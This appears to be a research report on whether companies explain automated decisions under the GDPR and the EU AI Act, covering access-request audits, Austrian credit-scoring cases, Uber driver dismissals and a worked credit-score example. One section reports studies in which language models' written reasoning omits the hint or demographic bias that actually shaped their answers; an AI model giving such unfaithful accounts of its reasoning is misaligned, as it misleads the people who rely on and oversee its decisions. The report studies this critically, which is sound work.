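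*Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* compares the replies that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp sent to two long-time customers in November 2018 and November 2023. Amazon's 2023 reply included 44 new files with old content, such as orders from 2012 and viewing history from 2014. Apple added folders with data from as far back as 2011. These additions are an improvement, but they also show that the 2018 replies were incomplete, which customers could not have known at the time.

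WhatsApp started sending data as easy-to-browse web pages, while LinkedIn changed little. Microsoft sent a short extract about Skype in 2018 and not much more in 2023, with nothing about the account itself or its emails. No service met all the requirements the researchers checked.

They asked for data but not for explanations. Even so, the 2023 replies contained some results of profiling. Amazon's shopping profile for the male user included the labels "female" and "shoes". He could see that "female" was wrong, but not how Amazon had arrived at the label or used it.

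### An order that nobody enforced

When the CJEU ruled on the refused phone contract in February 2025, the credit assessment company had spent more than five years under a final order to explain its assessment.

The customer, known in the court papers as CK, had first complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the company, then called Bisnode Austria, to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, citing a trade secret. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company and gave it two weeks to explain the logic or at least give adequate reasons why it could not.

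The company sent CK nothing more, and she then turned to the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision. In January 2020 the city refused to act because it thought the company had already told her enough. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the administrative court that heard her next appeal, found that the city had exceeded its powers, because an enforcing authority has to carry out a final decision and may not decide the case again.

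The wording of the order was also a problem. Only the company could supply the explanation, so the way to force it was a daily fine until it did. Before imposing one, Austrian law requires the enforcing body to specify exactly what the company must do, so that everyone can tell when it has done it. "Meaningful information about the logic involved" does not tell a layperson that. The Vienna court therefore asked a university professor to turn the phrase into something enforceable. The professor's opinion, which arrived in February 2022, listed four items as a minimum:

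- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula behind it
- the value the company had given CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. Eight days after receiving the opinion, the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much, whether CK had to be able to verify the explanation, and what should happen if the explanation contained trade secrets or other people's data.

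### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, settling the dispute that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi began in 2017. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The main purpose is to let her give her view and contest the decision.

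Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot refuse on the ground that its system is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. None of the 26 home insurers had offered their customers this kind of counterfactual.

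The judges also dealt with the contradiction between the good credit standing the company had reported to CK and the refusal she received. If the company had given the operator a different profile from the one it showed her, she had a right to see that profile and learn how the company had produced it.

The ruling gives less support to the professor's list, which was built around the formula. The Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, had proposed a stricter test than the court adopted. According to AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, that test required an explanation to let the person objectively verify that the stated method and criteria led to the result. AlgoSoc pointed out that such an explanation is hard to keep short and in plain language, especially for complex models. Whether anyone can check it is a separate problem.

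A company that claims information is secret now has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow this, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of the balancing in advance. The absolute protection that Custers and Heijne found in Hungarian law is hard to reconcile with that reasoning.

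The ruling makes a company's duty clearer, but it may not make it easier to enforce. An official deciding whether to stop a daily fine could check off the professor's four items, but deciding whether an account of the "procedure and principles" is clear enough takes more judgement and gives the company more to argue about.

### A score can be a decision

CK's case had also been on hold for more than a year while the CJEU decided a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. That case concerned a common reason explanation requests fail. The bank that refuses a loan may not know how the agency calculated the applicant's score, and the agency may reply that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. In a conference talk on German credit scoring, Blasek (2025) shows how an applicant can ask both and receive only general information.

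In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The credit agency then has to explain the score, even if the bank formally makes the final decision.

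The person may still have to show that the bank relied on the score, and courts disagree on how much proof this takes. In April 2025, a regional court in Bavaria presumed that a business that pays for an agency's scores relies on them, unless there is evidence to the contrary (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). Austria's highest administrative court has set a stricter standard.

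### Austria after the ruling

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), responded to the CJEU's judgment within two weeks. In March 2025 it wrote to the trade association for financial service providers and asked it to inform the credit agencies among its members. The authority warned that a general description of how scoring works would probably no longer be enough and that an explanation had to address the individual's own case. It also reminded the agencies to submit any secrets for balancing against the individual's right of access, and said it could fine agencies that failed to answer properly.

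In May the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to another complaint about a credit agency, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. This was probably the same agency as in CK's case, because both had merged with another company on the same day. The agency had told the complainant that it made no automated decisions and held no specific scores on him or her. But the court proceedings revealed that it had sent a score of 2.02, meaning "very good creditworthiness", to companies that asked in 2016 and 2018. The agency should have disclosed this data in response to the original access request.

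The agency also claimed trade secrecy but never identified the secrets or submitted them for balancing, despite the court's repeated requests. Almost six and a half years after the complaint was filed, the court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain its scoring.

A newer complaint was decided faster. In August 2024, noyb helped someone complain about the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided in September 2025 that KSV1870 had broken both the rule on automated decisions and the duty to explain them, and gave it four weeks to provide the information.

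An order can also produce a longer answer that is still inadequate. In a case that reached the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2025), Austria's highest administrative court, a company had added to its original answer and argued that the dispute was over. The public body that had brought the appeal disagreed and explained in detail why the new answer still did not meet Article 15(1)(h).

The same court then made it harder to get an order at all. In April 2021 a man asked a credit agency for his data. The agency did not explain its scoring, and in January 2022 the data protection authority ordered it to do so. A lower court upheld the order in November 2025, having found that a mail-order company looked up the man's score in April 2019 and that such companies could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments.

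In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) annulled that judgment. The possibility of an automated decision about the man was not enough, and the lower court had not established that anyone had made one or how it had affected him. In its appeal, the agency had mocked the idea of having to explain a decision it might have influenced "somehow, somewhere, at some time".

The court's position follows from a narrow reading of the GDPR, but it makes explanations hard for people to obtain. The man needs evidence of what a shop's software did two years before he asked, the kind of obstacle Edwards and Veale described in 2017. The shop's payment for the score would have created a presumption in his favour in Bayreuth, but the judges in Vienna expressly held that the payment could not replace a finding about his own case.

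### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola had stronger evidence of a decision because several had lost their work. Worker Info Exchange helped a driver in Portugal and members of the App Drivers & Couriers Union, a British union, bring three cases. They brought the cases in Amsterdam because both companies controlled the drivers' data from the Netherlands.

The drivers had some success in the first round in 2021. According to the ADCU union's statement *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*, the court ordered Uber to reveal the ratings for individual trips without identifying the passengers. It also found that Ola had made automated decisions when it deducted money from drivers' earnings.

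The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went much further in three cases it decided on 4 April 2023. The first concerned four drivers who lost much of their income when Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) describes. In the second, six drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their average ratings. The third concerned Ola's "fraud probability score", its profile of each driver's earnings and how it allocated trips. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*, the court classed several of these practices as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and deactivating accounts.

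Uber had argued that its employees were significantly involved in the dismissals. The judges called this human review no more than a "symbolic act", according to the trade publication TaxiPoint. They ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the drivers to understand why they had been dismissed. The companies could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining a decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record kept by an EU agency. Unlike Uber, the Finnish insurer that attributed its price to an insurance officer never had to show what the officer did.

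Six months later, the drivers returned to court over the order. According to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had sufficiently explained one driver's dismissal but not those of two others. It ordered Uber to pay them €584,000, equivalent to 146 days at the €4,000 it set for each further day of delay. The judge also questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, a union that was effectively a party to the dispute.

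Eurofound's record of the case has no later update, so it is unclear whether the two drivers ever received an adequate explanation. Uber did explain at least one other driver's dismissal to a court's satisfaction, which makes it less likely that its systems were impossible to explain.

The Dutch data protection authority has since imposed far larger penalties. In 2026 it fined Uber almost €825 million after an investigation into practices that included deactivating drivers without warning, according to Just Auto's *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m*. Uber has appealed. The authority had also fined Uber €10 million in 2023, partly for making access requests needlessly difficult, after complaints from more than 170 French drivers. These fines may change how Uber treats its whole workforce, but they go to the state and do not give any driver an explanation.

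### Regulators mostly deal with other problems

In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, coordinated a review of the right of access. Thirty-two authorities took part and 1,185 controllers responded. Two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average to high, much better than the audits found.

The difference in method probably explains much of the gap. The authorities relied largely on controllers' answers to a questionnaire, while auditors judge the replies that requesters receive. An organisation can have a sound written procedure and still send a poor reply. The review found that larger organisations and those with more requests tended to comply better, which suggests that practice helps. However, California's data brokers often failed to answer even the requests they receive most, so that inference needs caution.

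Explanations take up little of regulators' time. The survey by Custers and Heijne found only two complaints about automated decisions. People who do not know that software made a decision will not complain about it, so the small number is poor evidence that they are content. But it does mean that authorities have had few chances to develop a practice or to punish an offender as a warning to others.

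Even penalties that concern profiling may rest on a duty other than explaining decisions. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the lender Caixabank Payments & Consumer €3 million and ordered it to change its practices, because it had profiled customers without properly informed consent. A lender could comply with such an order by rewriting its consent forms, without telling refused applicants any more about the reasons.

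California's privacy regulator has become more active, but it too has concentrated on simpler duties. In 2025 it fined Honda $632,500, partly for demanding too much information from people who wanted to use their privacy rights, and the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million for failures that included not honouring opt-outs. Along with the later fine against Ford, these fines give companies a reason to fix their forms and identity checks. The regulator can test those with a web browser, but it would need access to a company's records to judge an explanation.

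### What people gain by acting together

In their 2018 study, Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten had volunteers send more than a hundred access requests as a group. The researchers hoped that collective requests would make poor replies easier to spot, shift the balance of power and encourage organisations to be more open. They did not measure whether any organisation changed its behaviour afterwards.

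*Qualitative In-Depth Analysis* describes a 2022 study by Bowyer and colleagues in which ten people filed four or five requests each and encountered non-compliance and poor answers. Leschke and colleagues (2023) automated the filing of requests. Software can send more requests and track the deadlines, but organisations could answer every request with the same standard text. Controllers might also treat large numbers of automated requests as abusive, especially if the EU adopts its proposed limits on access requests.

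An organisation that acts for people can help them in court as well as send letters. Worker Info Exchange could show the Amsterdam judges that several drivers had received similar dismissal notices, and it had the means to return to court when Uber's answers were inadequate. A single driver without an income would have struggled to do either. The drivers' cases also produced rulings on matching, pricing and ratings, which affect everyone who works through the apps.

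However, few of the access requests in noyb's cases received a good reply, even with lawyers behind them. The involvement of a well-known campaign group evidently does not make companies take the duty seriously. Expert help matters more at the next stage, when the group can pay for a complaint and keep it going for several years.

### Few orders have produced a known explanation

Court results are the fairest test of the view that enforcement is what is missing. The table shows the latest known result of each case.

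| Case | Period | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| CK's refused phone contract | Final order October 2019, CJEU ruling February 2025 | The company had sent nothing further by the time of the referral in 2022 |
| Second complaint about an Austrian credit agency | Complaint December 2018, ruling May 2025 | Order to explain within four weeks |
| KSV1870 | Complaint August 2024, decision September 2025 | Order to inform the complainant within four weeks |
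| Score requested by a mail-order company | Request April 2021, ruling June 2026 | Court annulled the judgment upholding the order to explain |
| Uber dismissals | Appeal ruling April 2023, penalty ruling October 2023 | One sufficient explanation, and penalties for two failures |

Only one person in the table is known to have received an explanation that a court accepted. Others may have received one after the 2025 orders without it becoming public, because neither companies nor complainants have a duty to publish it. The record does not support a confident claim that a court order leads to a good explanation, even for these people, who had the support of lawyers or a campaign group.

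Pressure has had a clearer effect on the earlier stages. A formal second letter nearly doubled the share of satisfactory replies from app vendors, and lawsuits have led to the disclosure of scores and shown that some human reviews had little substance. Courts have also ruled that a trade secret does not automatically justify a refusal and that a score can count as a decision, which removes two of the easiest excuses. An applicant who writes to a credit agency today has a much better legal argument than CK had in 2018, but it is still unknown whether she gets a better reply.

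The Austrian cases also give some support to the view that the right will have little effect in practice, because each step a court adds to the test is another that an ordinary person can fail. They provide much less evidence about whether a good explanation exists, because in most of them the company claimed secrecy or denied that there was a decision, and nobody found out what its best explanation would look like.

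Whether companies explain more may depend on the size of the penalty. At €4,000 a day, refusing to explain the two dismissals would cost Uber €1.46 million a year, about 0.003 percent of its 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion. The Dutch authority's fine, if it survives the appeal, is nearly 1.9 percent of turnover. A company could pay the first amount to keep its methods private, but the second is large enough to make explaining cheaper.

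## Can anyone check that an explanation is true?

A person who receives a single explanation usually cannot check it. People who can compare several cases or inspect the system can disprove some false explanations, but confirming that an explanation is true is harder. Researchers have rarely tried either. The clearest tests concern people-search websites, adverts and video recommendations, where a researcher can know part of the answer in advance. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on replies from lenders, insurers or employers.

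### Why audits rarely score truth

To check whether a reply is true, an auditor needs to know the correct answer from another source, and such a source is rare when the reply explains a decision. For example, an insurance customer knows her age and address but not how the insurer combined them to set her price.

Even stored data can be hard to check. The two customers in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* had not filled their accounts with controlled data, so they could not strictly compare the data they had entered with the data they received. The researchers conclude that nobody can prove a service has sent everything. An obvious gap can prove that a reply is incomplete, and they were sure that Microsoft's was because it lacked the registration data. When they checked the data for accuracy, they could only point to suspicious entries, such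 as old addresses that a user had deleted from Amazon.

A reply also doesn't reveal whether a true explanation was available. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. In "shallow" opacity, the affected person doesn't know how the system reached its result, but the organisation could find out. In "standard" opacity, the organisation's experts don't know either. In "deep" opacity, nobody could find out. A person who receives a vague letter can't tell from it which kind applies.

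### A credit score with a known formula

An invented lender makes the problem easier to see. It scores applicants with this formula and approves those who score at least 650:

Score = 600 + 2 × income in thousands of euros − 40 × number of late payments − 30 if the postcode is on a list

An applicant earns €45,000, has one late payment and lives in a listed postcode. Her score is 600 + 90 − 40 − 30 = 620, so the lender refuses her. If she lived outside the listed postcodes, she would score 650 and get the loan. The lender could explain the refusal in several ways.

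| Explanation | Type | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|---|
| "We consider income, payment history and address." | Generic | Which data the lender uses for everyone |
| "Without the late payment, we would have approved you." | True but partial | One way to reach 650, but not that her address counted against her |
| "We did not use your address." | False | Something untrue about the decision |
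| "Your income added 90 points, your late payment cost 40 and your postcode cost 30." | Faithful | What produced her score |

The partial explanation may do as much harm as the false one. It is correct, because she would have scored 660 without the late payment. But if the listed postcodes are mostly in areas where an ethnic minority lives, the explanation leaves out the fact she would need for a discrimination claim.

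One pair of applications can expose a false explanation. If the two differ only in the postcode, and the lender uses the same formula for both but approves only one, the postcode must have affected the decision.

The same test can also miss the problem. At an income of €40,000, the lender refuses both applications, although the postcode lowers one score by 30 points, from 640 to 610. For people with one late payment, the postcode changes the decision only at incomes from €45,000 to just under €60,000. For people with no late payments, the range is €25,000 to just under €40,000. Testers who chose incomes outside these ranges could send hundreds of pairs of applications without detecting the postcode's effect.

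If the lender disclosed scores as well as decisions, every pair would show the 30-point difference. Matching decisions in a few pairs are therefore weak evidence that a factor played no part, and matching scores would be much stronger evidence.

Most applicants could not run even one pair. They have only one address, and giving a lender a false one could be fraud.

A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong decision. Suppose the late payment belongs to someone else with the same name. The lender would be telling the truth when it said the payment lowered the applicant's score by 40 points, but it should have approved her.

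### People-search sites and the reports they sell

People-search sites let anyone look up a person's address, phone number and relatives, and many charge for a full report. So researchers can buy the report on themselves and compare it with the site's reply to their access request.

In *What to Expect When You're Accessing*, Take, Young and colleagues did this with 20 popular sites. Four researchers looked themselves up, including one California resident and one EU resident. Every site listed at least one of them, and nine listed all four. The researchers sent access requests and bought 12 reports.

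Only BeenVerified and its sister site PeopleLooker sent the same report that they sell, and only to three of the four researchers. BeenVerified said it could not verify the fourth researcher's identity. The likely reason is that it held an address from a temporary stay more than six years earlier, which the researcher had not thought to give. The old address may therefore have kept the researcher from discovering that the site's data was outdated.

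The paid reports also cast doubt on other sites' answers. Spokeo replied through its online form that "No data is associated with your account". This may have been literally correct, because the researchers were not customers, but Spokeo was selling reports on them. It also told the researcher in the EU that the GDPR did not apply because its information came from social network profiles that the researcher had made public. The paid report included the researcher's home address, which was not on any social network. Researchers can rarely show, as they could here, that an organisation's stated reason is false.

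Some refusals may still have been lawful. California's law does not treat publicly available information as personal information, and Spokeo relied on this exception when it refused the Californian researcher.

Counting replies would have missed most of this. Van Kempen and colleagues list the study's response rate as 82 to 100 percent. They also doubt, fairly, that 20 people-search sites can reveal much about data brokers in general. The method is still useful for studying any company that sells information about people. But a paid report shows only what the company sells, and the company may hold more. The report also doesn't show how the company worked something out. For example, Spokeo's reports included an estimated income, and the researchers could not tell how Spokeo had arrived at the figure.

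### Explanations of adverts and videos

Online platforms explain some of their automated choices without waiting for a legal request. Facebook, for example, introduced a "Why am I seeing this?" button next to its adverts. Researchers could test the explanations by becoming advertisers.

For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (early 2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues asked 35 Facebook users to install a browser extension, which recorded 26,173 adverts the users saw and the explanations that came with them. The researchers then aimed their own adverts at these users, so that they knew which characteristics they had used to target them.

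Facebook's explanations mentioned at most one of the characteristics the researchers had chosen, however many there were. Which one appeared depended on its type and on how many users shared it, with common characteristics more likely to appear than rare ones. These explanations were true but incomplete, and they could leave out the more sensitive characteristics. Others included characteristics the researchers had never selected, with wording that the advertiser "may" have chosen them. Such a statement is hard to call false because of the word "may", but it would mislead most readers.

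Even these researchers knew only part of why a user saw an advert, because that also depends on an auction between advertisers, which the study left for later work. Its results are now mainly of historical interest, because Meta, Facebook's owner, has since given more of the targeting to AI systems that look for a suitable audience themselves. An advertiser today therefore knows less about why a particular person saw an advert.

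A later test of Google had a better result. For *Marketing to Children Through Online Targeted Advertising* (2023), researchers placed an advert aimed at viewers of a single YouTube video. Each time they collected the advert, Google's explanation correctly gave the video as the reason. The test shows that a platform can explain a choice correctly when the reason is simple. It covered only the simplest kind of targeting, with one reason to report, and the researchers did not present it as a full audit.

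TikTok did worse with its explanations of why it recommends a video. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou tested accounts that liked videos, shared them, followed other users or did none of these. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), many of the explanations were very generic, for example that a video was popular in the user's country. Others cited things the account had never done, such as commenting on a similar video.

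The researchers could recognise a false claim about commenting because they controlled the accounts, but they could not check whether a video's popularity was the real reason for recommending it. Auditors who control an account can therefore disprove some explanations without learning the true one. The results may also become outdated quickly, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time.

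### Why one recipient cannot detect a false explanation

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare an automated decision to a refusal at the door of a nightclub. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour will give some other reason. If he blames a woman's shoes, she knows what she is wearing but not whether he lets in other people in the same shoes. Campaign groups investigate such clubs by sending people who differ only in the characteristic they suspect is the real reason for refusals.

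Le Merrer and Trédan prove that the same problem arises when a person can use a computer system only remotely. They assume that she can submit her details and see the decision and the explanation, but cannot inspect the model, and that the organisation may be dishonest. They also assume, in her favour, that she always gets an explanation, that it refers to her real details, and that it is consistent with the decision. A single explanation can meet all these conditions and still hide a factor that the organisation does not want to admit using.

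For the invented lender, such an explanation might be "We refuse everyone who earns less than €50,000." The applicant earns €45,000 and the lender refused her, so the statement fits everything she can check. It is false, because someone with the same income, no late payments and an unlisted postcode would score 690 and be accepted, but she would have to find such a person to know that.

The proof shows what a dishonest organisation could do, but is not evidence that organisations do it. It also shows that a false explanation of this kind must conflict with the system's answers in some other cases, which gives investigators some hope of detecting it. However, when Le Merrer and Trédan tried this with a neural network trained on German credit data, they found that someone comparing several explanations would have a low chance of noticing a conflict in practical settings.

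They suggest that people pool their observations, or that researchers develop ways for an organisation to prove mathematically that its explanation is true. Pooling works only if the explanations are specific. Two customers who both received the statement about income could compare their cases and disprove it, but they would have nothing to compare if they had received the same list of pricing factors instead.

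### One refusal can have many true explanations

An organisation can mislead someone with a true explanation. The applicant who scored 620 could have reached 650 by earning €60,000, by having no late payment or by living elsewhere. All three explanations are true, and the lender can choose which one to send. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a counterfactual that leaves out the postcode might be a sufficient explanation.

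Complex models give the organisation far more explanations to choose from. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* reports an experiment on a German credit dataset with 20 pieces of information about each person. With a common type of complex model, every person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.

The explanation also depends on the method used to produce it. The researchers applied four established methods to one model's prediction about one person. One method gave strong weight to the first piece of information, while another gave the most weight to the ninth. All four methods are defensible, and each measures something slightly different.

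The choice of model can change the explanation even when it does not change the decision. In another experiment, a simple model and a complex one agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, but they could give quite different explanations even when they agreed about a person. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. A lender could give a customer advice based on such a counterfactual and then make it useless by updating its model.

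These results concern complex models, explanations produced after the decision, and two sides with opposing interests. The researchers argue that under those conditions there is usually no single true reason for a decision. An auditor can reject an explanation that contradicts the model's behaviour, but often has no basis for deciding which of the remaining explanations is correct. A law that demands faithful explanations can therefore forbid false statements about a complex model, but it cannot make an organisation provide a single true explanation if none exists.

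### Evidence that could help more than an explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people other evidence for contesting a decision. One proposal is to let them query the model a limited number of times with different details and see its estimate each time. The applicant could change her postcode and see her score rise from 620 to 650. She would see the same 30-point effect at an income of €40,000, where she could not have detected it from the decisions alone.

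Another proposal is to tell her how often equally good models disagree about her. Some of the choices a lender makes when training a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start the training. Different choices would have produced models that perform about as well overall but treat some people differently.

Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. By the lender's own standards, 70 models are wrong if she should be approved, and 30 are wrong if she should be refused. A lender that picked one of these models at random therefore had at least a 30 percent chance of making the wrong decision about her. She can use that figure in an appeal without understanding how the models work.

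The calculation assumes that the lender's data about her are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. It also reveals little about a person on whom all the models agree, because the models could all be wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations that use software to let people also submit evidence that the model never considered. They take this idea from human decisions. A professor who accuses a student of cheating, for example, can consider the student's handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Such evidence may settle the matter even if nobody can explain the software's result.

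All this would cost the lender money, because it would have to train extra models that meet the same fairness standards and answer more letters. It might also have to expose some of its business methods. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest a decision means little without such evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

A harder problem is that the organisation would still supply most of the evidence. The applicant could not check that the lender had chosen the 100 models fairly, or that the query tool used the same model that had refused her. The proposal assumes both sides want the correct decision. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

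### Reasons written by language models

An employer can ask a language model to assess a job application and write down its reasons. The model generates those reasons as text, and nothing guarantees that they match what produced its recommendation. They may still look like a meaningful explanation because they are fluent and mention details of the person's career.

Researchers test this much as one would test the invented lender, by changing one detail, seeing whether the answer changes, and then checking whether the stated reasons mention that detail. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent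 of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent of the time. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily a faithful one.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a similar problem in hiring. They gave language models job applications that differed in signs of the candidate's race or gender, along with realistic details about the employer. The rates at which models recommended an interview differed by up to 12 percent between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

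Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Exam questions with planted hints also differ from real applications. But the studies show that reading a model's reasons is not enough to check them, and that someone with access to the model can test them with little effort.

An employer has that access, but a rejected candidate does not. An employer that copies the model's reasons without testing them can pass on a false explanation in good faith. Müller argues that people currently need the humans who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it. An employer that relies only on the model's own account cannot reliably do this.

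### Simple scorecards and direct inspection

These difficulties do not apply equally to every system. The invented lender could explain its decision exactly by sending the applicant its formula with her figures filled in. Górski points out that some real credit models also follow a formula that a person with some expertise can understand. One is logistic regression, the method the online shop Mister Spex disclosed to Wulf and Seizov. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* accepts that much of its criticism probably does not apply to such models, although in 2022 its authors knew of no research on how they fare when the two sides have opposing interests.

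A single applicant still could not tell whether the lender really used the formula it sent her, but a group could. The invented formula has four fixed numbers, which are the starting score of 600 and the three amounts for income, late payments and postcode. Four applicants who know their own details and scores can calculate all four numbers if their details differ enough, and a fifth can then test the result. A similar scorecard with 20 factors would need at least 21 applicants, plus one more for the test.

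This works only if the lender discloses scores, uses the same formula for everyone and has no hidden factors. If the calculated formula fails to predict the extra applicant's score, at least one of these conditions is not met. The expert in CK's case proposed a similar check against other people's scores.

For complex models, a regulator can examine the system instead of the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* recommends that an examiner who can query the model ignore the company's explanations and test the model's decisions, using data the examiner chooses. A regulator could run thousands of applicants through the invented lender's system twice, with and without a listed postcode. It would quickly find the people refused a loan because of the postcode, without publishing the formula.

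Such an examination can answer a precise question, such as whether addresses affect refusals, but it cannot always show that an explanation is the true one. Even an examiner with the source code and training data could check only whether the company had applied its explanation method properly and whether the results were consistent with the model. A regulator may also lack the staff and computing power to retrain and test a system built by a large team.

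## Do the newer explanation laws remove the known causes of failure?

The newer laws remove only some of the causes of failure. They weaken the excuse that a human made the decision, and most require organisations to tell people that software was involved. They do less about vague answers and give an individual no practical way to check whether an explanation is true. The best known, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, will probably have no practical effect before December 2027.

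### Who can use Article 86

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk. Article 86 lets a person ask a deployer, the organisation that uses such a system, to explain a decision it based on the system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an official online version of the text, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

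In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) go through the systems on the list, which include software for hiring and dismissing staff, admitting and grading students, granting public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. Article 86 leaves out one part of the list, the safety components of critical infrastructure.

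Home insurance is not on the list, so the 26 insurers that provided the best evidence on explanation requests would not owe their customers an explanation under Article 86. The entry on creditworthiness also excludes software that detects financial fraud. An airline that checks customers for both poor credit and stolen cards, as Lufthansa told researchers it did, could argue that the fraud check had stopped a payment.

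Article 86 is broader in one respect than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, because it also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of AI output. It is less clear how much the output must influence the decision. A non-binding recital refers to decisions based mainly on the output, while Wendehorst and Dorffner would include any use that could substantially influence the result. An insurer could no longer avoid giving an explanation just by saying that an employee made the final decision, but it could still argue that the employee gave the software's score little weight.

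The AI Act does not specify what an explanation must contain or when it is due. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses commissioned by the same ministry, fills the gap with recommendations. It advises deployers to answer free of charge, normally within a month, and to include:

- the main reasons for the decision and the personal data behind it
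- how much each criterion counted
- the most important effects on the person
- roughly how the system works and how much it contributed
- whether an employee could have corrected the result, and whether anyone did

An answer that followed this list would be far better than the typical insurer's letter. The last item would also commit a company to a specific account of the human review. But these are recommendations, so a company could send much less and argue that it had covered the "main elements".

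### Companies can still classify themselves out

A system can be on the Annex III list and still not count as high-risk. Its provider, the company that develops it, can decide that it only performs a narrow procedural task, for example, or does preparatory work for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption.

New York's hiring law had a similar weakness, in that employers decided for themselves whether it covered their software. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that Article 86 does not apply when the provider has validly classified the system as exempt, but they argue that a deployer cannot avoid the article by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for a minor task.

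Authorities can also check whether the exemption applies. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), which reproduces a European Commission presentation, notes that providers must document their reasons and that authorities can overrule them and impose fines. The person affected has less information. A provider that claims the exemption has to enter its system in an EU database, and the original act required the entry to include a short summary of the provider's reasons. A 2026 amendment removed the summary, so the public entry shows which exemption the provider claimed but not why it thought the exemption applied.

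### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Most of the AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those rules will apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

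The amendment postpones three sections of the act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections.

In December 2025, when the postponement was still a proposal, the Commission told national governments that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect, because no system would count as high-risk until the classification rules applied. The final regulation postpones the same three sections, so this reasoning still holds.

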